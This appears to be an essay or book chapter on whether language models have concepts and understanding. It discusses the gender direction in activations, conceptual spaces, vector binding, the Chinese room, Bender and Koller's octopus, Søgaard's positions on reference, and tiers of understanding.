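How we interpret a position along the line also matters. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish properties that come in degrees, such as loudness, from those that do not. For loudness, a stronger activation may mean a louder sound. For a property without degrees, it more plausibly reflects how strongly the text suggests the property, or how prominent the property is. So if "the nurse" lands slightly on the female side, the model may represent the nurse as probably a woman, rather than as slightly female. With a cutoff at zero, the nurse counts as female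 on either interpretation.

### Conclusions and corrections

Someone with the concept of being female can use it to work out who could be a child's mother. The steering experiment on LLaMA-2 measured only the next word, so it couldn't show whether the model does this.

Beckmann and Queloz describe two views of what it takes for a use of a concept to be incorrect. The first requires only that other people can judge the use to be wrong, as users do when a chatbot calls a male nurse *she*. The second requires that the internal state have the function of representing something, which again raises the question of what training selected that state for.

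The first view sets a low bar, since people also say that a clock is wrong, and a clock has no concept of time. I think a more useful test is whether the model can correct itself. Suppose we give it "My brother is a nurse" and it continues with *she*. We could then give it the whole passage and check whether the activation for the nurse moves to the male side and whether the model fixes the pronoun. A person with the concept would usually notice the conflict. We would learn something about the model from this test whichever theory of error we prefer.

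### Can gender combine with everything else?

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which says that anyone who can think that the doctor is female and that the bridge is old must also be able to think that the doctor is old, and that any other person they can think about is female. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) contrasts this with a weaker view that it attributes to Peter Carruthers, on which being able to combine concepts in some of these ways is enough for genuine conceptual thought.

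The paper applies these standards to a simple artificial agent that sorts objects by hidden properties. The agent assigns each object it can represent a value for each property, so every value applies to several objects. The paper counts this as a moderate freedom to combine values with objects, which meets the weaker standard but not necessarily Evans's.

The gender direction automatically has a similar kind of generality, because every activation has a projection onto every direction. *Doctor*, *bridge* and *seven* all have a gender number, and we can add the gender vector to any of them. But being able to do this arithmetic doesn't show that the model can use every result. If *seven* has a gender number of −0.3, that may only reflect the words it occurs with, and later layers may not use it.

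Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument against neural networks in 1988. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) replies that any model which handles sequences it wasn't trained on must have learned some parts and some rule for recombining them. The more interesting question is therefore whether the model has learned the parts and rules we think it has. A model could handle *actress* and *waitress* by adding "female" to a role, or it could have learned the two words separately.

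Lovering and Pavlick ran the closest experiment to a test of this kind, although it used networks that process images and is now four years old. Their pictures fell into 18 classes with invented names such as *dax* and *blick*. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and either clean or fuzzy edges. Five networks turned the pictures into vectors, and the researchers trained linear classifiers to detect each attribute from those vectors.

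To see whether the networks reused an attribute, the researchers trained a classifier for an attribute such as "horizontal" on some classes and tested it on others. They then removed one attribute's main direction and checked whether the other attributes could still be read. The networks passed both tests, as well as a third that used pairs of pictures differing in only one attribute, where the predicted class had to change accordingly.

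The networks failed when Lovering and Pavlick tested whether these attributes caused the predictions. Removing "horizontal" should have reduced performance to chance on classes defined partly by that layout and left the rest unaffected. One possible reason is that they reported results after removing only the strongest direction for each attribute, so the information might have survived elsewhere, as in Gonen and Goldberg's cleaned word vectors. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that better tools could bring the results closer to what was expected.

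For gender, researchers could train a classifier on royal titles and test it on words for relatives, then remove gender from "my elderly sister" and check that *elderly* remains. The steering results are suggestive but mixed. The gender vector in LLaMA-2 didn't affect capital letters, but steering towards *beautiful* in other Llama models had side effects on *soft*. People's own ratings overlap in similar ways, so requiring perfect independence may be too strict.

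### Concepts as regions

So far I have treated "female", "woman" and "gender" as if they were nearly the same concept. Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces helps distinguish them. In his theory, objects are points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size, brightness or temperature. Similar objects are close together, and a concept is a region of the space.

Consider an invented space with two dimensions, age and gender. *Man* is at (1, 1), *woman* at (1, −1), *boy* at (−1, 1) and *girl* at (−1, −1). Then

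man − woman = boy − girl = (0, 2)

The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is the same as the difference between those for "boy" and "girl", so it can't be the concept of a woman. It leaves out everything that distinguishes a woman from a girl. It is closer to a quality dimension, and represents a contrast between two concepts.

The contrast does help to define the region. In one version of the theory, each concept has a typical example, and every point belongs to the concept whose typical example is nearest. A point *x* is nearer to *woman* than to *man* exactly when

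x · (man − woman) < (length of man² − length of woman²) / 2

Here both vectors have the same length, so the right side is 0 and the condition is that the gender number is negative. The man − woman direction therefore fixes one boundary of the region for *woman*. The difference woman − girl, (2, 0), fixes the boundary between women and girls. A real word-vector space would need many more boundaries, including some to separate women from mares and hens.

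Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, explains that for Gärdenfors a natural property is a region within a single domain, such as colour, and typically corresponds to an adjective. A natural concept is a bundle of such properties. So the gender direction together with a cutoff might represent something like the adjective *female*, while *woman* needs several properties. To have the concept of gender itself, a model would have to be able to treat the dimension as a topic, for example by saying that *mother* and *father* differ in gender. A model could choose every pronoun correctly without being able to do that.

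Gärdenfors also requires the region for a natural property to be convex, which means that everything between two of its members is a member too. All the points on one side of a cutoff form a convex region, so *female* would meet this requirement. Hernández Conde argues against the requirement. For neural networks, convexity at least has the advantage of surviving the stretching described in the first section, because stretching keeps straight lines straight. But stretching alters distances, so it can change which typical example is nearest to a point.

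### Why concepts might be vectors

*Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, by Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, makes the best-known case that vectors can represent human concepts. It starts from the evidence psychologists have found for several theories of concepts that seem incompatible. People are quicker to judge that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, which suggests that concepts have typical examples. But people also use definitions, reason about causes, and invent categories for a single occasion, such as "items you'd take from your home in a fire".

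A vector can accommodate all of these. The vector for *robin* can be closer to *bird* than the vector for *penguin* is, which explains why robins seem more typical. Language models turn phrases as well as single words into vectors, so they can go from a definition to a word and back. Piantadosi and colleagues propose that people store one vector for each concept and transform it differently for each task, such as judging similarity or producing a definition.

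Their concepts are points, whereas Gärdenfors's are regions, a difference that *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) also sets out. They do not claim that a point has meaning by itself. They compare it to the way a computer that has only whole numbers can handle fractions. We can store 1/2 as the pair (1, 2) and 1/3 as (1, 3), and add pairs by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

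This gives (5, 6), or 5/6. The pair (1, 2) is a fraction only because of how the computer uses it. With other rules, the same pair could be a position on a chessboard. By the same reasoning, man − woman is a concept only if the rest of the network uses it as one, so we can't tell from the geometry alone whether it is.

Adding vectors is not enough to combine concepts, because a sum doesn't record which things go together. Take four invented vectors:

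- doctor = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- nurse = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- male = (1, 1, 1, −1)
- female = (−1, −1, −1, 1)

Adding all four vectors gives (2, 0, 0, −2) whether the woman is the doctor or the nurse. Piantadosi and colleagues describe a solution from vector symbolic architectures, which are systems designed to store symbols as vectors. Such a system binds two vectors by multiplying the numbers in matching positions. It can then add several bound pairs and later divide the sum by one vector to recover its partner.

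| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply doctor by female | (−1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Multiply nurse by male | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Add the two products | (0, −2, 2, 0) |
| Divide the sum by doctor | (0, −2, −2, 0) |
| Divide the sum by nurse | (0, 2, 2, 0) |

The dot product of (0, −2, −2, 0) with *female* is 4 and with *male* it is −4, so the doctor is female. The last row shows in the same way that the nurse is male. The recovered vectors aren't exact, because the other pair leaves some noise behind. With random vectors of thousands of numbers, the noise is nearly at right angles to every stored vector, so it barely changes the dot products. Repeated binding can build lists, trees and logical formulas, which makes binding a serious answer to the old objection that networks cannot combine concepts systematically.

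But it shows only that a vector system can bind concepts, and language models may do it differently. Piantadosi and colleagues mention evidence that recurrent networks trained on language may learn something similar, but treat the question as open. Today's models also avoid part of the problem because they keep a separate activation for each word. The doctor's gender can be in the activation for *doctor* and the nurse's in the activation for *nurse*.

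Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that binding works best with random vectors, but random vectors don't place *robin* near *bird*. Vectors that capture similarity are therefore poorly suited to binding. Transforming the same stored vector in different ways for different tasks might solve this, but nobody has yet built a complete system that does this. They also acknowledge that language models still struggled with causal reasoning, combination and analogy in 2024, and that it is unclear what in a brain would correspond to the numbers in a vector.

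Hu and colleagues object that this theory treats concepts as static vectors, whereas context moves each word's activation in its own direction. This counts against a theory on which *piano* always has exactly the same vector, but less against one that already allows a different transformation for each task. Hu and colleagues suggest that a concept stays stable through its relations to other concepts, which is close to what Piantadosi and colleagues say about meaning.

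My main reservation is that if a vector system with the right operations can imitate any other system, then almost any finding about human concepts is compatible with their being vectors. The proposal is a useful reply to people who say vectors could never be concepts, but it gives us little reason to think that a particular vector, such as man − woman, is a concept.

### Symbols and abilities

Fodor thought of concepts as something like words in a language of thought. Lovering and Pavlick list his five conditions: concepts cause things in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they combine to form thoughts and complex concepts, people learn many of them, and different people can share the same ones. We can conclude that turtles are slower than Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" only if we use the same concept of a rabbit both times,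 rather than two similar ones.

A direction seems badly suited to this because it gives graded positions. If *sister* is at −1.10 and *queen* at −0.80, it is unclear whether they have the same property or only similar ones. A cutoff would make both count as female, but the cutoff has to be part of the model. In Lovering and Pavlick's tests, the researchers' own classifiers supplied the cutoff, and the tests applied to the network and classifiers together. A network could therefore pass without ever making the distinction itself.

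However, even Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a system of symbols, so the format of the vectors does not decide whether the direction is a concept. On their view, the direction would be at most the part of the symbol visible in the activations. The network would also need operations that treat every instance of the symbol alike and build larger thoughts from it.

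Other philosophers hold that a concept is an ability, such as the ability to tell women from men and reason about the difference. A direction can't be an ability, but it can be part of what gives the model one, as a gear is part of what lets a clock keep time. Ablation is the natural way to measure how much the direction contributes. If the model could still sort, infer and combine after the direction was removed, the ability would mostly depend on something else.

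These philosophers disagree about whether the word "concept" applies to an internal state or to what a person or model can do with it. They could still agree about the experiments on the gender direction. If the model passed every test with the direction and failed them without it, someone who thinks concepts are abilities would say the model has the concept because of the direction, while Piantadosi and colleagues might say the direction is part of the concept.

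### From a description to a word

The evidence that language models organise concepts as people do is stronger when we look at many concepts together. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and has to supply the word. For both "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and "Earth's natural satellite", the correct answer is *moon*. They used the activation from which the model predicts the word as the model's vector for the concept.

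Their main model was Meta's LLaMA3-70B, which had not been trained for conversation. For everyday objects, it gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example of the task and 89.4% after 24 examples. It got similar results with different descriptions of the same concept, which is better evidence of Millikan's kind of tracking than anything we have for gender. Scrambling the words in a description made the model less accurate, so it was using at least some of the sentence's structure.

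In another test, the researchers gave the model an example that paired the description they were about to ask about with a wrong label. When the model saw only this example, it copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word. This suggests that it was doing more than looking up the nearest match.

The researchers then compared the concept vectors with human judgements. Their baselines were FastText word vectors, which are similar to word2vec's, and "sense vectors", which give each meaning of a word its own vector.

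| Test | FastText | Sense vectors | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with people's similarity ratings | 0.464 | 0.513 | 0.776 |
| Same odd one out of three as people | 43.5% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Correct category, such as animal or food | 77.9% | 85.1% | 90.6% |

Guessing would score 33% on the odd-one-out test, and the researchers estimated from disagreement between people that the best possible score was about 68%. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. The vectors also predicted ratings on particular features, such as how fast an animal is compared with other animals, with a correlation above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature. They also predicted some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects, particularly in areas that respond to categories such as faces and places.

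The relations among the vectors stayed much the same when the examples in the prompt changed, and they were similar across the better models. Among the 67 models Xu and colleagues tested, those whose structure was closer to LLaMA3-70B's did better on a range of language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. I would be cautious about this result because LLaMA3-70B is itself one of the better models. Good models may resemble it because they had similar training, and the shared structure may not be what makes them good.

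Most of these results concern things like the moon and cheetahs, and none tests a gender direction. They support the view that a concept's place depends on its relations to many others, which makes it less likely that one difference vector contains a whole concept. Xu and colleagues warn that models don't necessarily use these vectors when they write ordinary text. The reverse dictionary shows that the model can form a humanlike concept vector when a prompt leads it to one, but not how often it does so otherwise.

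### What the recovered features lack

*From Found to Designed* argues that the features researchers recover from language models are not concepts in the usual psychological sense. Human concepts support communication and remain stable across occasions and people. But when researchers retrain sparse autoencoders from different random starting points, only a fraction of the features reappear. The ones that reappear are concentrated in a fairly small group that matters to the model's behavior. The paper adds that a language model's design doesn't force features to combine by reusable rules, and that performance drops as tasks require more complex combinations.

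The argument about combination seems to me stronger than the one about unstable features. Instability may come from the autoencoder, since two autoencoders can divide the same activations differently. Xu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also found agreement between models, which suggests that relations among concepts are fairly stable even if the lists of features are not. But a design that permits systematic combination doesn't guarantee it. *From Found to Designed* recommends building models with explicit concepts, though it concedes that this alone wouldn't make the concepts combine properly and that researchers would still need a way to tell a genuine concept from a correlated feature.

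Ordinary tests may not show whether a model has a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a few questions are usually enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, and teachers know which questions expose those misunderstandings. This is why we trust someone who can define a haiku accurately to recognise one. If a model misunderstands in ways that no person would, it can answer the same questions correctly and still lack the concept. Asking a model to define *female* therefore tells us less than asking a child.

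*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests borrowing methods from research on animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. Scientists who study them can't rely on fluent explanations, so they have had to find cleverer tests. The speaker also says that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. This makes the tests attractive, but we can't simply score them the same way, because a model might find some other route to solving a task that reliably shows a concept in infants.

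An experiment on gender could use an invented animal, so that the model is less likely to have memorized the answers. Researchers could tell a model that adult female brolls have striped tails and that males never do, then ask whether a striped broll could be somebody's father, and whether its young daughter will have stripes when she grows up. The training text contains no brolls, so the model would have to combine what it knows about being female with the new fact about stripes. The researchers could then remove the gender direction and ask again, along with control questions about what brolls eat. If only the answers that depend on sex got worse, the direction would do much of what people expect a concept to do.

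## What do people mean when they ask whether a model understands?

Suppose a model passes the test with the brolls but fails it once researchers remove the gender direction. Two people could agree about these results and still disagree about whether the model understands the word *female*. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on language technology. They asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer cited this result in 2023 to show how divided the field was. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what researchers think now. The question is difficult because each person had to decide what would count as a non-trivial sense.

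### Five things the word can mean

The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference. So a word can refer to something the speaker can't pick out. In one common sense, understanding *elm* means being able to pick out elms, and the test is whether someone does so. Researchers can give this test to a model that accepts pictures. For a model that accepts only text, they need a theory of content, which raises all the difficulties that came up for man − woman.

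Putnam did know that elms are deciduous trees, so he could conclude that they lose their leaves in autumn. People who care about this kind of understanding look for correct conclusions, preferably in unfamiliar cases. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a huge table of possible conversations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models aren't literally such machines, since they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a model may still answer a familiar question correctly from memory.

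Philosophers often use "understanding" to mean a grasp of how facts are connected. Someone who understands solar eclipses can explain why they happen only at new moon, and can work out that a much smaller moon would never cover the sun completely. Correct answers to what-if questions and an internal mechanism that produces many facts from one principle are both good evidence of understanding in this sense.

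Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that understanding is not a hidden event behind intelligent behavior. A person who understands chess can play it, follow somebody else's game and notice an illegal move. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point about a pupil who learns to write 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil may feel a flash of insight, but if he later writes 1000, 1004, 1008, he hasn't understood. On this view, the evidence for understanding is what someone can do in a wide range of circumstances. A gender direction might help explain a model's ability, but we could say that the model understands without finding one.

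Understanding can also refer to the experience of meaning, which differs between hearing a sentence in a language you know and hearing one in a language you don't. A model's own reports are weak evidence of such experience, because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. Researchers therefore look for features that theories of consciousness treat as essential, such as feedback loops or a "global workspace" that combines information from separate parts of a system. Millière and Buckner report broad agreement that models built on the transformer, the usual design for language models, lack these features. They also see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. The public seems to disagree. In a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming, which Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of the American adults surveyed attributed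 at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more tended to attribute more. This survey is newer than the one from 2022, but the respondents and the question were different.

Neither content nor ability entails consciousness. People can respond to words that flash on a screen too briefly for them to see consciously, so even humans can process a word's meaning without experiencing it. Someone who believes that consciousness depends on a living metabolism can accept every finding about the gender direction. To conclude from those findings that a model is conscious, we need a further premise, such as that any system which processes information in the right way is conscious.

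### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that a computer could pass every test of conversation and still understand nothing. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back the characters it specifies, which are excellent answers. The people outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese.

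1. Searle carries out the same program as a computer that answers questions in Chinese.
2. Searle does not understand Chinese.
3. If carrying out the program were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle would understand it.
4. So carrying out the program is not enough.

The first premise is acceptable as an idealisation. Working out a single answer from a language model with pencil and paper would take far longer than a lifetime, but it is conceivable. The second premise is hard to deny. Most critics attack the third, because Searle is only one part of the room. Nobody expects a computer's processor or a single neuron to understand Chinese by itself. According to this "systems reply", if anything understands, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and paper.

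Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that one head could contain two systems. For example, when someone asks in Chinese who stole the money in a story, the answer is right, although the English-speaking Searle doesn't know there was a theft.

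Research on directions gives this reply a specific example. If Searle worked through a language model by hand, one of his sheets of paper would contain the activation for "My sister is a doctor. After work". Its position along the gender direction is a number that would affect which pronoun he passed out of the room, but he wouldn't know that the number had anything to do with gender. His ignorance isn't evidence for or against the number having content.

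According to the "robot reply", the system would understand if it had cameras and arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only send him more symbols. Other critics suggested a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagined replacing the neurons with water pipes and valves that he operated, and said that neither he nor the pipes would understand. But single neurons don't understand Chinese either, even though the brain they make up does, so the whole system of pipes might understand too.

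Searle later stated the general premise that the arrangement of symbols (syntax) neither constitutes nor is sufficient for their meaning (semantics). Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Paul and Patricia Churchland showed in 1990 how intuition can mislead us about such claims. They imagined a nineteenth-century critic who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they are much too long and weak to see.

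The thought experiment is most persuasive about experience. Searle knows he doesn't understand Chinese partly because reading it is nothing like reading English. This supports the claim that following rules doesn't give the person following them an experience of meaning. We learn much less from the thought experiment about ability, because Searle stipulates that the room answers every question well.

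### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue for a narrower conclusion, that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as written words, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Their main illustration is a hyperintelligent octopus that listens in on two people who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages and becomes able to imitate one of the people. Then the other person invents a catapult and describes it. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't connect the description with any object, so it can't give useful advice about building one.

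1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from words.
3. Words alone do not reveal what they are related to.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

*Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, which is what a speaker intends to communicate. Anyone who thinks that inference can be enough for meaning will reject this first premise, as Piantadosi and Hill do. They point out that *justice* is meaningful although there is no obvious object to connect it with, but their view is less convincing for a word like *catapult*, which does have an obvious object.

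The second premise is true by definition, because *Climbing towards NLU* counts a system as a language model only if it is trained only to predict text. Most current chatbots were also trained on people's ratings of their answers, and many on pictures, so the argument would have to be extended before it applied to them.

The octopus example is meant to support the third premise. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult. But they think Bender and Koller overlook that a sufficiently clever octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. Goldstein and Levinstein concede there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses about the world, but they cite 2024 work by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers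 on sequences generated by hidden processes. The geometry of the activations matched what an ideal observer of the sequences would believe about the hidden process.

This is good evidence that form can reveal the structure of whatever produced it, which the third premise seems to rule out. But different things can share a structure, as Goldstein and Levinstein accept. The octopus might work out that a catapult has a part that stores energy and a part that releases it, and still not know which of the many possible devices with such parts the islanders have built.

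Other philosophers think that the octopus's words can refer to catapults even if it has learned nothing about them. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of speakers that goes back to when the thing was first named, so people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models, whose words come from people who belong to such chains. Millière and Buckner see an obstacle in Kripke's requirement that each speaker intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, since it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Koch replies that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because it makes the model continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that passing on a name doesn't require any intention.

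New names are harder to explain, because a model can draw a figure out of typed characters and invent names for its parts that no earlier speaker has used for them. In any case, this argument concerns only what the words refer to. A printed encyclopedia contains words that refer to catapults, but nobody thinks it understands them.

Actual models also differ from the octopus because they can learn from the large amount people have written about levers, ropes and catapults. If a model gives good advice about building a catapult, the octopus may have failed only because it had too little to read. The advice wouldn't show that the model's word *catapult* has the relation to the world that Bender and Koller require. Millière and Buckner also warn against the opposite mistake, the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model can only predict words because its training rewarded prediction.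 Natural selection favoured animals that reproduced, but animals do many other things too.

### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard sorts views in the debate by their answers to three questions: whether a model grasps relations among words, whether its words refer, and what makes them refer. The answers allow sixteen combinations, but he finds only five in the literature and defends a sixth.

| Position | Relations among words? | Reference? | What would fix the reference | Example |
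|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | – | Searle |
| 2 | Yes | No | – | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | The structure inside the model | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Links to people who use the words | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots | Feedback from people | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Both internal structure and outside links | Søgaard |

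He suspects that people who hold position 1 really hold position 2. Language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to guess, and guessing well requires knowing, for instance, that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. His test for this kind of understanding is whether the model has a "world model", by which he means a broad network of concepts whose relations people can interpret. This test is easy to pass, because he says WordNet, the dictionary database, can count as a world model, and few people would say that a database understands anything.

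Søgaard argues against position 5 with a thought experiment about copying. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that training on human feedback changes none of its numbers. The model before this training and the chatbot after it are identical, yet according to position 5 only the chatbot's words refer. If people then put copies of both online, some of the identical files understand language and others don't, depending on which one they were copied from. He finds this absurd. Defenders of position 5 can reply that reference, like money, depends on history. A perfect forgery can be physically identical to a banknote and still not be money. Coelho Mollo and Millière also fit the position imperfectly, because they allow that prediction alone may be enough in limited domains.

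Position 4, by contrast, is too permissive. Søgaard imagines two models that learned from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with *door*. One relies on the link between *slam* and *door*, the other on an accidental link between *Benny* and *door*. The models have the same connections to the people who wrote the text and differ only internally, so position 4 gives no reason to say that either understands better. Søgaard concludes that internal structure and outside connections both matter, and that their importance varies by word. A model's internal structure might determine what *red* refers to, while what a person's name refers to depends more on the chain of people who have used it.

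### Matching two languages without a dictionary

Søgaard prefers position 3 to position 2 mainly because researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary from two sets of word vectors without using any translations. The four invented vectors from the beginning show how. Suppose a model trained only on German has learned the same arrangement, turned by 90 degrees.

| English | Vector | German | Vector |
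|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0.2) | Mann | (−0.2, 1) |
| woman | (1, −0.2) | Frau | (0.2, 1) |
| king | (4, 0.2) | König | (−0.2, 4) |
| queen | (3, −0.8) | Königin | (0.8, 3) |

The distances between the English vectors match those between the German vectors, even though none of the vectors themselves match. *Man* and *woman* are 0.4 apart, and the only German words at that distance are *Mann* and *Frau*. We can tell those two apart using *king*, which is 3.00 from *man* and 3.03 from *woman*. All six distances are different, so someone who knows neither language can match all four English words to their German translations.

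Real languages match only approximately and have far too many words to compare by hand. One method that Søgaard describes trains two networks against each other. The first transforms the English vectors, and the second is trained to distinguish the results from real German vectors. Once the second network can no longer distinguish them, the German word nearest to a transformed English word is often its translation.

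The argument is that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax and relations among words, so they must have learned more. The premise seems wrong. The method requires only that the relations among words be similar in both languages, and they will be if English and German speakers use their words in similar ways. Someone who holds position 2 would therefore expect the method to work.

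Matches between language models and image models are better evidence, because image models don't learn from words. These matches also lead Søgaard to distinguish weak from strong reference. A word has weak reference if it relates to some representation of the world, such as the vectors an image model computes for dogs, and strong reference if it relates to the world itself, in this case to dogs. He claims that the matches support at least weak reference. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the image vectors must themselves be about dogs before they can connect a word to any dog.

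The researchers, not the language model, compute the match, so we can ask what the match does for the model. Søgaard answers that models do better at their tasks when their structure is more similar to that of other languages or of knowledge databases. That is relevant evidence, but better training could improve both the structure and the performance. An old objection is that structural matches are easy to find if we can choose the relations freely. Søgaard replies that cosine distance fixes the relations in advance. But models that behave identically can have different cosines, as the stretched model showed, so he still needs a reason to prefer one way of measuring the space.

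### Three tiers and their mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz start with a single notion of understanding, which they assume is fundamentally a grasp of connections. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects, and tie each tier to a mechanism that researchers can look for.

At the tier of conceptual understanding, the model connects different appearances of the same thing by representing them with one direction. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

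A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects things that happen to be connected in reality, such as Michael Jordan and basketball. The feedforward networks make most of these connections. Their weights can turn the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge into a vector that also points towards "in San Francisco". Those weights don't change after training, but a model can also keep track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does when it updates its record of the board after each move.

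Principled understanding brings many facts under one rule. Its mechanism is a circuit, a group of components that carries out a definite procedure. The main example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle of 113 positions, where 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but failed on new ones, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100%.

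The researchers found that the network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add those, as in the earlier example of the weekdays. It does this on several circles at once and combines the results to identify the exact answer. By disabling parts of the network at different points in its training, the researchers found that the circuit for this method had been forming gradually before the sudden improvement. Training also penalised large weights, and this penalty later removed the memorised answers.

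A circuit of this kind stays fixed after training, so discovering a rule while solving a new problem is a separate ability. Beckmann and Queloz write that language models typically find this harder than people do, and cite the ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. That assessment is now dated, because models trained to reason step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o3 in late 2024, have scored much higher on the original version of the test.

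A sceptic can object that if understanding is defined as consisting of connections, a network that works by connecting features understands by definition. Beckmann and Queloz quote Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections", but he used it for one kind of understanding, the kind we get from a clear overview, not as a general definition. Searle could accept every detail of the addition circuit and still reply that nothing in the network *sees* the connection.

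A pocket calculator also applies a general procedure to numbers it has never added before, but hardly anyone says that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network learned its procedure, while engineers designed the calculator's. But then a network with the same circuit would not understand if a programmer had typed in its weights, so understanding would depend on how the network got its circuit as well as on how the circuit works.

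Even so, a model can fail to meet their definition. The addition network failed the test for principled understanding while it was only memorising. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb are enough. A sceptic who rejects the word "understanding" for all three tiers can still use the tiers to describe what changed in the addition network.

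### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed a test for whether people are arguing only about a word. They stop using the word and its synonyms, and try to state their disagreement in other terms. Any disagreement they can still state is real, and if they can't state one, the dispute was verbal.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on every measurement anyone has made of a model's gender direction. The direction separates new texts about women from new texts about men. Removing it makes the model worse at choosing pronouns and at inferring who could be a child's mother. The model also corrects itself about the male nurse. Ana says the model understands the word *woman*, and Ben says it doesn't. If Ben has to explain his view without the word "understand", he might say any of the following.

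| Ben's objection | What they disagree about | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| "We shouldn't use that word for machines." | How to use a word | A decision about usage |
| "Its states are about texts, not about women." | What fixes content | Theories of content and the model's training |
| "It will fail in cases that nobody has tried." | A prediction | More experiments |
| "It has no experience of what the word means." | Consciousness | Theories of consciousness |
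| "I wouldn't let it summarise my medical records." | How far to rely on it | Its error rate and the cost of errors |

Only the objection about usage is purely verbal. Ana and Ben could agree about past measurements and still predict different results for new ones, because a model may have information that it fails to use in some situations. The objection about content would remain even if they agreed about all future experiments on the finished model, since on some theories content depends on the model's history.

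The objection about experience may be the hardest to analyze further. Chalmers thinks some disputes end in concepts too basic to restate in simpler terms, and consciousness is a plausible example. If Ana asks Ben what he means by "experience", he may be able to offer only synonyms.

Ben may hold several of these views at once and move between them. If Ana answers his prediction with a successful experiment, he might reply that the model still has no experience of meaning. That could be true, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers who split almost evenly in the 2022 survey may have had any of these disagreements in mind.

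### Why the choice of definition still matters

Even a purely verbal choice about whether to say "understands" can have consequences, because people draw conclusions from the word. If a colleague explains one clause of a contract well, we say that she understands contracts, and we expect her to handle the next clause too. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this inference is risky with language models, because a model uses many mechanisms of very different quality at the same time. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. In logic problems, circuits that respond to whether the premises are plausible can override a circuit that correctly follows the form of the argument.

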